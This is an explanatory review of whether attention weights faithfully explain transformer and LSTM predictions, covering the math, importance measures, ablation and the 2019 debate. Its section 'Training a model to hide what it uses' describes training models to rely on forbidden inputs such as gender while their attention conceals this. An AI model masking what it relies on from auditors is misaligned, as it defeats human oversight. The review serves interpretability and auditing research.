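# Attention weights as explanations in transformer models: faithfulness, and the effect of correlated inputs

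## How attention weights are computed, and what would make them an explanation

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word; in biological models, it can be an amino acid, a short stretch of DNA or a gene. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and nearly all large language models now use it. The transformer's central operation, attention, updates the vector representing one token with information from the vectors of other tokens.

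For each token, attention assigns every token in the sequence a weight between 0 and 1, and these attention weights sum to 1. Researchers often draw the weights as a heat map and interpret them as a record of what the model relied on. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this interpretation on text classifiers in *Attention is not Explanation* and rejected it, and it has been disputed since.

### From tokens to weights

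A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and adds information about the token's position. Attention multiplies this vector by three learned matrices to produce three new vectors, called the query, key and value. The queries and keys determine the attention weights, which are used to compute a weighted average of the values.

To find how much of token j goes into the new vector for token i, the model takes the dot product of i's query and j's key (it multiplies matching components and adds the results) and divides by √d, where d is the number of components in a query or key. The result is a score. The softmax function then turns all the scores for token i into shares: it takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. If the queries, keys and values form the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the whole computation fits in two lines:

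A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

output = AV

Row i of A holds the attention weights of token i, and row i of the output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Dividing by √d keeps the scores from becoming too large. If the components of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so vectors with more dimensions tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which stalls training.

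The softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Its weights sum to 1, so one token's weight can rise only if another's falls. Models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, which makes those tokens' weights exactly 0.

An attention head is one such computation with its own three matrices. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with queries, keys and values of 64 components, and multiplied the joined results by a further output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this is the same as computing each head's output separately and adding the outputs. They also distinguished the weights A, which mix information across tokens, from the value and output matrices, which act on each token's vector separately and determine what information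 moves.

The original transformer stacked six layers on its input side, and GPT-3 has 96. Each layer consists of attention heads followed by a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A residual connection adds the result of each of these two steps to the token's existing vector instead of overwriting it. Leaving aside some rescaling (layer normalisation), a token's vector at any depth is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything earlier layers have added, including each head's output.

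### A three-token example

Suppose a head is computing the new vector for a token from three tokens, whose scores after division by √d are 1, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are about 2.718, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 6.437. Dividing each exponential by this total gives weights of about 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155.

Let the value vectors be (1, 0) for token 1, (1, e) for token 2 and (0, 1) for token 3. The letter e here stands for a small number that measures how far token 2 departs from a copy of token 1. The output is

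0.422 × (1, 0) + 0.422 × (1, e) + 0.155 × (0, 1) = (0.845, 0.155 + 0.422e).

With e = 0 this is (0.845, 0.155), and with e = 0.1 it is (0.845, 0.198). Such near-copies are common: a text may use the same word twice, and the expression levels of two genes may rise and fall together across cells.

### Why people read the weights as explanations

People were reading attention weights as explanations before the transformer existed. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) presented attention as part of a translation system and plotted its weights as a grid, with the words of each language along one side. The grid looked like a word alignment. For "European Economic Area", the weight moved ahead to "Area" when the system wrote "zone", then back through "Economic" and "European" as it wrote the adjectives. When it wrote the article in "l'homme", the system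 put weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of a French article depends on the word after it.

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could yield more interpretable models as a "side benefit", and noted that the behaviour of many heads seemed related to the grammar and meaning of sentences. The weights are appealing as an explanation because they come from inside the model, they require no extra computation, and a share of 40 per cent looks easy to interpret. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, still cite the direct interpretation of the weights as a reason to build explanation methods on them, but grant that the weights do not directly determine the model's output.

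*Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compared attention weights with word alignments from fast-align, a separate statistical tool. The two partly overlapped, but because the systems were built to translate rather than to align words, attention could produce alignments that matched neither the tool's output nor the researchers' intuition.

### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can therefore be plausible without being faithful. In practice, a heat map over inputs is faithful if it reflects what the model's output depends on. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's prediction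 is wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights indicate a correct answer, but the highlights don't reflect how the model reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor improved human performance is a test of faithfulness. They worry that a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be worse off than one who sees no explanation.

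They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

With attention, it helps to keep apart three questions that a single heat map can seem to answer at once:

- What does this head mix? The weights answer this exactly, since they are the shares in the average.
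- What does the model's output depend on? This also involves the value vectors, the other heads, the residual connections and every later layer.
- What is true of the world? Whether "zone" translates "Area", or whether two amino acids touch in a folded protein, takes evidence from outside the model.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) gives a clear example of how attention weights can describe a head's mixing without showing how much the output depends on that head. In the first layer of TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, two heads had equally concentrated attention on a multiplication task (an entropy of 0.22, where lower means more concentrated), but only one had a large effect on the output when disabled. Even a faithful explanation of a model can be wrong about the world, because the model can depend heavily on something false, and the explanation will then include that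 error.

### Three ways to measure what the output depends on

Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output from removing or masking one input token. In the three-token example with e = 0, let the model's output y be the first component of the head's output, which is 0.845. Removing a token makes the softmax redistribute that token's weight among the remaining tokens.

| Change to the input | y afterwards | Change in y |
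|---|---|---|
| Remove token 1 | 0.731 | −0.114 |
| Remove token 2 | 0.731 | −0.114 |
| Remove token 3 | 1.000 | +0.155 |
| Remove tokens 1 and 2 | 0 | −0.845 |
| Set token 1's value vector to zero, keep the weights | 0.422 | −0.422 |

Tokens 1 and 2 together supply all of y, but removing either one changes y little because the other compensates. Token 3 has the smallest weight and adds nothing to y, yet removing it changes y more than removing any other single token, only because it takes a share of the weight. Zeroing a token's value vector gives different results from removing the token. All of these figures are correct, but they measure slightly different things, and the differences between them are large when inputs duplicate each other.

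The same thing happens outside neural networks. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), a study of models that combine many decision trees, found that adding copies of an input lowered that input's measured importance. In a task whose answer depended on two inputs jointly, copying one also raised the measured importance of the other. Heat maps rest on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, and copied inputs violate that assumption.

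A second weakness of leave-one-out is that removing a word may produce a text unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the example of a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. If the word is replaced with a mask symbol, the model receives an input that never appeared in that training. Its output then depends largely on how it was set up, including its random starting values, so the importance score also reflects these arbitrary factors. They propose training on partly masked inputs as well, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. This does not help explain a model that has already been trained.

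Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when a token's vector changes very slightly, rather than when the token is deleted. Jain and Wallace computed it with the attention weights held fixed, which excludes any effect an input has through the weights. In the example, the gradient of y with respect to the first component of each value vector then equals that token's attention weight (0.422, 0.422 and 0.155). The gradients and weights match here by construction, and later layers would normally make them differ.

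Gradients also miss important inputs where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. This function rises from 0 to 1 as x grows from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. If the model's final output is f(2y) and y = 0.845, the output is 1 and every gradient is 0. Leave-one-out fails too, because removing token 1 lowers 2y only to 1.46, which leaves the output at 1. Removing tokens 1 and 2 together lowers the output to 0.

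Ablation means disabling a part of the model, such as a head, and measuring the effect on the output. Researchers can replace a head's output with zeros (zero ablation), its average output over a reference set of inputs (mean ablation), or its output on unrelated text (resample ablation). As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zero ablation removes both the head's average contribution and its response to the particular input, while mean ablation removes only the response. A head that produces the same useful output for every input would therefore look important under zero ablation and useless under mean ablation.

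The larger difficulty is that other parts of the model can make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported this for whole attention layers. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found it for single heads in several model families, although the repair was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Some of the repair came from layer normalisation alone, because removing a head often shortens the vector and the rescaling then amplifies what is left.

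*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 Small, using a well-studied task in which the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. The model normally prefers the correct name by a margin of 2.57 in logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities. Ablating three heads that help to write that name changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. This result comes from one small model and one sentence template, so the size of the effect should not be assumed to hold for other models, but it shows that a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head does nothing.

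Researchers disagree about how this compensation works. Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that become active when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, gradually weakened a signal in four larger models that were judging statements true or false. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. On their account, these components were already opposing the signal before the ablation, and their opposition weakens with the signal, without any backup switching on. They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the two-name task, where seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach responded in proportion to the signal, and all seven opposed it. Both accounts imply that a single ablation can understate what a head does.

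All three measures are therefore proxies. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out are insufficient on their own for interpreting a model, but use them because their meaning is at least well defined. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still lists deletion, gradients and attention weights as estimates of a token's importance, and argues that no single metric suffices across tasks. If attention weights disagree with one of these measures, either may be wrong. Disagreement with several measures that have different weaknesses is stronger evidence against the attention weights.

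### The linear algebra of near-copies

In the example above, tokens 1 and 2 had identical value vectors, so moving weight from one to the other did not change the output. Now suppose their value vectors are (1, 0) and (1, e), which get closer to identical as e approaches 0, and let M be the 2-by-2 matrix with these vectors as rows. If the tokens receive weights w₁ and w₂, together they contribute (w₁ + w₂, e·w₂) to the output.

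The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. If e is not 0, M has rank 2, and the right choice of w₁ and w₂ gives any point in the plane. If e = 0, M has rank 1, and every output lies on the horizontal axis.

The null space is the set of changes to the weights that leave the output unchanged. (Textbooks call this the left null space because the weights multiply M from the left.) For e = 0, it consists of all multiples of (1, −1), so moving any amount of weight from token 2 to token 1 doesn't change the output. For any other e, even a very small one, it contains only the zero change.

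Rank therefore doesn't distinguish e = 0.001 from e = 1, which is unhelpful in practice, but singular values do. Multiplying every weight vector of length 1 by M gives an ellipse, and the singular values are the lengths of its longest and shortest half-axes. With e = 0.01, they are about 1.414 and 0.0071. The long axis comes from raising both weights together, and the short one from raising one while lowering the other.

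The condition number of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. For M it is 2.6 at e = 1, about 20 at e = 0.1 and about 200 at e = 0.01, and it grows without limit as e approaches 0. A matrix with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned. The condition number bounds how much a relative error can grow when someone works back from a result to the weights that produced it. With e = 0.01, the result (1, 0.005) requires weights of 0.5 and 0.5, while (1, 0.006) requires 0.4 and 0.6. A relative change of 0.1 per cent in the result therefore changes the weights by 20 per cent, which is 200 times as large.

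When multiplying forwards, by contrast, moving 0.1 of weight from token 1 to token 2 shifts the result by only 0.001. Whether correlated inputs destabilise attention therefore depends on which of these two operations is involved.

Tokens 1 and 2 are an example of collinearity, in which one input, or its vector, is almost a linear combination of others. The simplest case is a strong correlation between two inputs. Two variables with correlation r have a correlation matrix with rows (1, r) and (r, 1). For positive r, its singular values are 1 + r and 1 − r, and their ratio, the condition number, is 19 at r = 0.9 and 199 at r = 0.99.

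Pairwise correlations can miss collinearity, however. No two of the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) are nearly the same, but the third is the sum of the other two. A large condition number also does not always indicate collinearity. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0.01) has a condition number of 100 because one row is 100 times as long as the other, even though the rows are perpendicular.

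## Testing attention by altering it: the dispute over text classifiers

In 2019 several groups changed models' attention weights and measured the effect on the output, to test whether the weights explain a model's predictions. They worked mostly with text classifiers built on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry a running summary forward. These were usually bidirectional LSTMs, which read the text once in each direction and produce a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. A word's hidden state draws on both passes, so it also carries information about the surrounding words.

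Attention in these classifiers is simpler than in a transformer. A single attention layer sits between the hidden states and the output, so each text has only one set of weights. The layer scores every hidden state against a query and averages the hidden states, without separate value vectors. A final layer converts the average into class probabilities. If the input is a single text, the query is a learned vector, the same for every text.

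### Weak agreement and interchangeable weights

Jain and Wallace trained such models on seven two-class datasets, ranging from film reviews to hospital discharge summaries, and on question-answering and inference tasks with paired texts as input. They reasoned that if attention explains predictions faithfully, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the predictions.

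They measured agreement using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation. It is the share of word pairs in a text that two measures rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. For the LSTM models, the average tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With leave-one-out importance, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. On the IMDb film reviews, the average tau for gradients was 0.37, which means that attention and gradients ranked about 69 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

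In their abstract, Jain and Wallace call attention weights "frequently uncorrelated" with gradients, a stronger claim than most of these figures support. They write in the note to their table that correlation does tend to exist, "just weakly". Nearly all of the long hospital documents showed a statistically significant correlation.

A low tau could be partly noise, because a long text contains many irrelevant words whose order means little. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this but offer two comparisons as evidence against it. Irrelevant words should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, yet those two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, except on one inference dataset. Attention also agreed much more closely with both measures in models without recurrence, where the encoder processes each word's vector separately and then averages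 the results. In those models, attention's average tau with gradients was between 0.48 and 0.84, and its agreement with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher than in the LSTMs.

Some of this better agreement follows from the model's design. Without recurrence, a word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor, as in the previous section's three-token example. In an LSTM, a word also affects the output through its neighbours' hidden states, and its own attention weight does not measure that influence. Jain and Wallace suspected that this caused the problem, because the model assigns weights to hidden states that may reflect the whole text, while the heat map shows them as weights on single words.

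Agreement between methods is a debatable test. According to Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Neely and colleagues object that it assumes one of the methods is nearly ideal, and they found little correlation among a range of importance measures.

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states of each text fixed, shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the predicted probabilities. For many texts the change was small, even when a single word had a large weight before the shuffling. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight, but shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

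Jain and Wallace then used an optimiser to search, for each text, for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets of weights fall on entirely different words. The difference was often close to that maximum. In the film review, the search moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was" and left the predicted probability of a positive review at 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading.

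The exception was when the model predicted that a patient had diabetes. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these patients' records are almost conclusive, so the prediction fails if attention moves away from them.

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

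Serrano and Smith (2019) used a less demanding test in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, an independent study from about the same time. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by importance, leaving aside how those states relate to the original words. Their classifiers sorted questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews. Some computed attention over all the words of a text, while others had a final attention layer over its sentences.

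Serrano and Smith set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and ran the final layer again. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, they compared erasing the largest weight with erasing one chosen at random. Erasing the largest nearly always had the greater effect, and the exceptions were mostly near-ties. But in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, neither erasure changed the predicted class, even though these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to weight. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is often spread out. For example, several sentences of a question may each be enough to show that it is about sport.

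They therefore went on erasing weights, from largest to smallest, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should take few erasures. For comparison, they erased weights in random order, in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight, and in order of that gradient multiplied by the weight. The attention order generally needed fewer erasures than the random order but more than the gradient order. In all 16 models with an encoder, texts where the gradient order needed fewer erasures outnumbered texts where the attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

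For recurrent models with attention over words, Serrano and Smith often had to remove a very large part of a sequence of hundreds of words before the model's decision changed. In several of their plots, the median or the lower quartile of the fraction removed was at or close to 1. Models whose encoders combined each word only with its near neighbours changed their decision after far fewer removals, and models with no encoder after fewer still. In the models with no encoder, ranking words by attention worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, although ranking by the product of the two was often more efficient. The differences between encoders support Jain and Wallace's suspicion about mixing, since a recurrent encoder can copy the evidence for a class into many hidden states.

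The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, which measures how a weight affects the class the model chose. Attention weights have no sign, so a large one may belong to a sentence that counts against the decision. Serrano and Smith recognise that importance could be defined more loosely, as influence towards any class. Their conclusion, that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, is milder than some later accounts of it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, credit them with finding that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused "catastrophic failures", but Serrano and Smith report no such finding.

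### The reply: weights are not free parameters

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but disputed the experiments with alternative weights. They first objected that a model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with all its others. Jain and Wallace had instead set the weights directly, separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights.

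The second objection was that alternative weights were easy to find. A two-class classifier reduces a text to a single number, and an average IMDb review has 179 words. The alternative weights only have to sum to 1 and reproduce that number, so very many sets of weights would work. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention offers an explanation, which need not be the only one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, all on LSTM classifiers for two-class tasks. The simplest replaced attention with equal weights in both training and use. This barely changed the F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of reported cases that are true, on two news datasets, where it fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. The score fell most on the diabetes task, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both news datasets because "attention is not explanation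 if you don't need it". Jain and Wallace had found their lowest correlations on one of these, which is used to classify messages as being about hockey or baseball.

Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention weights vary without an adversary. The weights were stable on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but varied a great deal for patients without diabetes. This makes the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found for the same patients less remarkable.

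In the third test, they took the weights from the trained LSTM and froze them into a simpler network that processes each word separately from its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not help a different model. The table gives the F1 scores, including those for equal weights in the LSTM and for the adversary described below.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | IMDb | SST |
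|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.902 | 0.831 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.879 | 0.822 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.863 | 0.812 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.888 | 0.817 |
| Simple network, weights from the LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.905 | 0.824 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.592 |

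On all four tasks, the simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned on its own, so the LSTM's weights evidently pick out words that are informative about the answer. But a word can be informative without the LSTM relying on it in the way its weight suggests. In the terms of the previous section, this test therefore bears more on what is true of the world than on what the model's output depends on.

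Wiegreffe and Pinter's fourth test addressed their own complaint about free parameters. They trained a complete second model for each dataset, rewarding it both for reproducing the first model's predictions and for producing different attention weights. Because these aims compete, Wiegreffe and Pinter varied the balance between them. On all four tasks, they found adversarial models whose attention weights diverged from the originals by more than 0.4 on average, out of a possible 0.69, with F1 scores about as high as the original models'.

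This result supports Jain and Wallace more than the title of the reply suggests. On IMDb, one adversary reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, no worse than the original model's. The adversary did worse on Diabetes, where the score had fallen to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that most of their results show that attention is easy to manipulate, but they think Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easy it is, since searching separately for each text finds much larger divergences for the same change in output.

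They gave more importance to the results of freezing the adversaries' weights into the simple network. On three of the four tasks, the network performed much worse with these weights than with the originals, and on IMDb and SST it performed worse than with equal weights. The exception was the anaemia task, where the adversary had stayed closer to the original model. On IMDb, the adversary itself still classified well. An LSTM can do this by collecting evidence from the whole text in the hidden state of an uninformative word and then attending to that word. The simple network has no such hidden state, so a large weight on that word doesn't help it classify the text.

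### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, turned the manipulation to a practical end. They asked whether someone could train a model that uses forbidden information, such as a person's gender, while its attention weights suggest otherwise. To the usual training loss they added a penalty:

penalty = −λ log(1 − total weight on the forbidden words)

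The constant λ scales the penalty. The penalty is about 0.01λ when the forbidden words hold 1 per cent of the attention and about 0.69λ when they hold half, and it grows without limit as their share approaches 100 per cent.

In their clearest case, an artificial one, they labelled biographies as male or female purely by the pronouns in them, so a model needed the pronouns to be fully accurate. An LSTM trained without the penalty put 96.8 per cent of its attention on the pronouns and classified every test case correctly. With the penalty, the pronouns' share fell below a millionth of one per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. A model trained on the same texts with the pronouns masked reached only 63.3 per cent accuracy, so the penalised model must still have been using them.

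The method did not always work. One task was to judge a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence, with the whole review forbidden. An LSTM's accuracy on this task fell from 76.9 to about 61 per cent. BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, stayed above 90 per cent while the share of its attention on the review fell almost to zero.

Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways in which models avoided the penalty. In the LSTM, the hidden states next to the pronouns also contained the gender. The model therefore still classified over 99 per cent of texts correctly when the researchers set the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training on the pronoun task. The weights were accurate for the hidden states, because the output no longer needed those of the pronouns. The error is to treat a weight on a hidden state as a weight on the word at that position.

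The model with no encoder, which cannot move information between words before attention, kept a small share of its attention on the pronouns (0.8 per cent under the stronger penalty). The pronouns' vectors grew longer during training, so their small weights could still contribute as much as large weights on shorter vectors. The weights were therefore misleading even about how much each vector contributed to the average. When Pruthi and colleagues removed the remaining attention on the pronouns, accuracy dropped from 99.2 to about 50 per cent.

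They also showed highlighted biographies to three graduate students, who judged whether gender had influenced the model's choice between "physician" and "surgeon". The students answered yes for 66 per cent of the predictions with ordinary attention and for none with the manipulated weights. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 against 3.00 on a scale of 1 to 4). The sample was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

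These experiments show that an auditor cannot infer from low attention that a model ignores a word, especially when the model's developer has a reason to hide that the model uses it. They leave open whether ordinary training also produces misleading weights.

### One text or two

Most of this evidence came from tasks with a single text as input. In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) propose that such tasks are a special case. With one text, the query is constant, so a word's score depends only on its own hidden state. They regard this kind of attention as a gate that scales each hidden state up or down, and hold that its weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. With two texts, such as a passage and a question, the query comes from the second text, so the weights on the passage depend on the question.

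They altered the weights in both settings. The table shows the accuracy of their standard recurrent model and the change in percentage points when they used equal weights throughout training and testing, or shuffled the learned weights at test time.

| Dataset | Input | Accuracy | Equal weights | Shuffled weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film reviews) | one text | 83.4 | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| IMDb (film reviews) | one text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −5.1 |
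| AG News (topics) | one text | 96.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| Yelp (ratings) | one text | 66.7 | −0.5 | −7.8 |
| SNLI (inference) | two texts | 75.7 | −41.8 | −41.0 |
| MultiNLI (inference) | two texts | 61.1 | −26.6 | −27.6 |
| CNN (questions on news) | two texts | 63.4 | −30.8 | −54.8 |

Results for translation were similar to those for the paired tasks. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention is interpretable when the model depends on it and cannot use it only as a gate.

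The design of the paired models weakens that conclusion. Their final layer receives only the weighted average of the first text. The second text affects the answer only by setting the attention weights, so making the weights equal removes it from the computation. On SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, accuracy fell to 33.9 per cent, about what guessing among three labels would give. This drop proves that the models need the information in the weights, but it doesn't show whether the word with the largest weight is also the most important.

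In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention correlated no more strongly with gradients on paired texts than on single texts. Their paired-text models had much the same design, and the average tau was 0.36 to 0.42 on SNLI, 0.20 on the CNN questions and 0.17 to 0.30 on bAbI, a set of artificial question-answering tasks. By contrast, Vashishth and colleagues found that removing the largest attention weight changed the output substantially more on paired tasks than on single-text ones.

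They also asked people to judge whether the three words with the largest weights were relevant to a prediction. The judges said yes for 98.5 per cent of examples on a bAbI task and 84 per cent on IMDb. After the weights were shuffled, the model was still correct despite giving the largest weights to irrelevant words in 74.5 per cent of IMDb examples, compared with 14.5 per cent for bAbI. The judges were measuring plausibility, and the IMDb result shows that attention weights can look plausible even when the prediction hardly depends on them.

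### Do alternative weights show that the actual ones are unfaithful?

The argument from alternative weights is that if attention weights explain a prediction, different weights should produce a different prediction. Very different weights often produce the same one, so on this argument the original weights do not explain it.

The first step is too strong. In the three-token example of the previous section, tokens 1 and 2 have identical value vectors, so all of token 2's weight can move to token 1 without changing the output. But the head still used the original weights, and both tokens did contribute to the output. The existence of other weights that give the same output doesn't make the original ones wrong. Pruthi and colleagues made the related point that the model never produces the alternative weights found by such a search, so nobody would be shown them as an explanation.

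The alternative attention distributions do refute the claim that the model made its prediction because it attended to these words and would have predicted something else had it attended elsewhere. Many people read heat maps this way. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that attention might give a sufficient reason for a prediction without giving every reason, but in such a case they would want a model to highlight all the plausible explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that whether a second explanation matters depends on the purpose. It doesn't undermine the first as a plausible explanation, but it should concern anyone looking for the single faithful one.

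There is also direct evidence that the test fails to separate faithful weights from unfaithful ones. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on hospital records. The average tau between attention and gradients was 0.24 to 0.49 in LSTM models and 0.55 to 0.89 in models that processed each word separately. Yet alternative weights left most predictions unchanged in both kinds of model. If such alternatives were a sign of unfaithfulness, they should have been rarer in the models where attention agreed better with the gradients.

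The alternative weights in the same study are hard to dismiss as a by-product of tasks that don't need attention, because adding attention to the LSTMs raised their AUROC (the probability that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one) by roughly 0.1. Jain and colleagues then replaced the learned weights, at test time only, with weights derived from a simple linear model of word counts. The AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.80 for predicting death within a year and rose from 0.79 to 0.81 for complications of knee surgery. So attention can greatly improve a model's performance even when it makes fairly little difference which of several sensible sets of weights the model uses.

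A lack of alternative weights would not prove the original ones faithful either. On the paired tasks, shuffling the weights ruins the predictions, but the weights still correlate only weakly with gradients.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries are trained models that produce the alternative weights themselves, which answers the objection that such weights are artificial. But each adversary is a different model from the original, with different hidden states. The two models may reach the same answer in different ways, and each one's weights may correctly describe how it got there. The adversaries show that good predictions do not guarantee a particular attention pattern, which matters to anyone who reads the pattern as a fact about the data.

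How easily different attention weights can produce the same prediction also depends on the hidden states. If the hidden states are nearly identical, any weighted average of them is nearly the same. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) reported that shuffling the weights significantly changed the outputs of LSTMs trained to keep their hidden states distinct, but had little effect on ordinary LSTMs on several datasets.

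The main evidence against reading attention as importance in recurrent classifiers is therefore the weak correlations and Serrano and Smith's erasure experiments. These results indicate that the weights carry some information about importance, but too little to trust for a single prediction.

### What the mathematics shows, and the step to transformers

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, observed that both sides had argued almost entirely from experiments. They studied a model simple enough to analyse exactly, with one multi-head attention layer, a linear output and no recurrence, and derived explicit formulas for its gradient and LIME explanations. LIME deletes random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

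The structure of the model already shows why the explanations differ. Let αₜ be the attention weight of token t in one head, and let uₜ be the number that the final layer assigns to that token's value vector, positive if it favours one class and negative if it favours the other. The head's contribution to the prediction is

f = Σ αₜuₜ

A heat map displays αₜ and omits uₜ, so it shows neither the direction of a token's influence nor its full size. Now hold the query fixed and change the token's vector slightly. By the chain rule, the gradient of f is

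αₜ[a + (uₜ − f)b]

Here a and b are the same vectors for every token in the text. The first term is the effect through the token's value, and the second is the effect through its score. A higher score gives the token more weight, which changes f only if uₜ differs from the average. The attention weight is thus a factor in the gradient, but the two rankings are sure to agree only if the term in brackets has about the same length for all tokens.

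Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a review containing the words "popular" and "questionable". Attention ranked "popular" first, but the gradient-based methods and LIME did not. Every method gave "questionable" high importance, but only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and deletion methods give more useful explanations than attention alone, though they acknowledge that those methods also have weaknesses. For this model, the algebra proves that attention weights omit part of what determines the output, but how much this matters in a given trained model is an empirical question.

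The results for recurrent classifiers carry over to transformers only in part. Serrano and Smith explicitly left open how multi-head attention and self-attention, in which tokens attend to each other, would behave in their tests. A transformer has many sets of weights, and residual connections carry information past each of them, so altering one set reveals little about the rest. Vashishth and colleagues found that shuffling the weights in BERT's layers substantially reduced accuracy even on single texts, which it had not done in their recurrent models. But their procedure disrupted how the token vectors were built as well as the final average, so the result shows that a transformer depends on attention but does not establish that any one weight measures importance.

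The mixing problem carries over to transformers more directly. Beyond the first layer, a transformer's token vectors contain information from other tokens, much as an LSTM's hidden states do, so a weight on a token's position doesn't apply to that token alone. Transformer attention can also be manipulated. Pruthi and colleagues blocked the forbidden and permitted words in BERT from attending to each other, so that only a special classification token could attend to both. On the pronoun task, they reduced that token's average attention to the pronouns from 80.8 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent, and accuracy stayed at 99.9 per cent.

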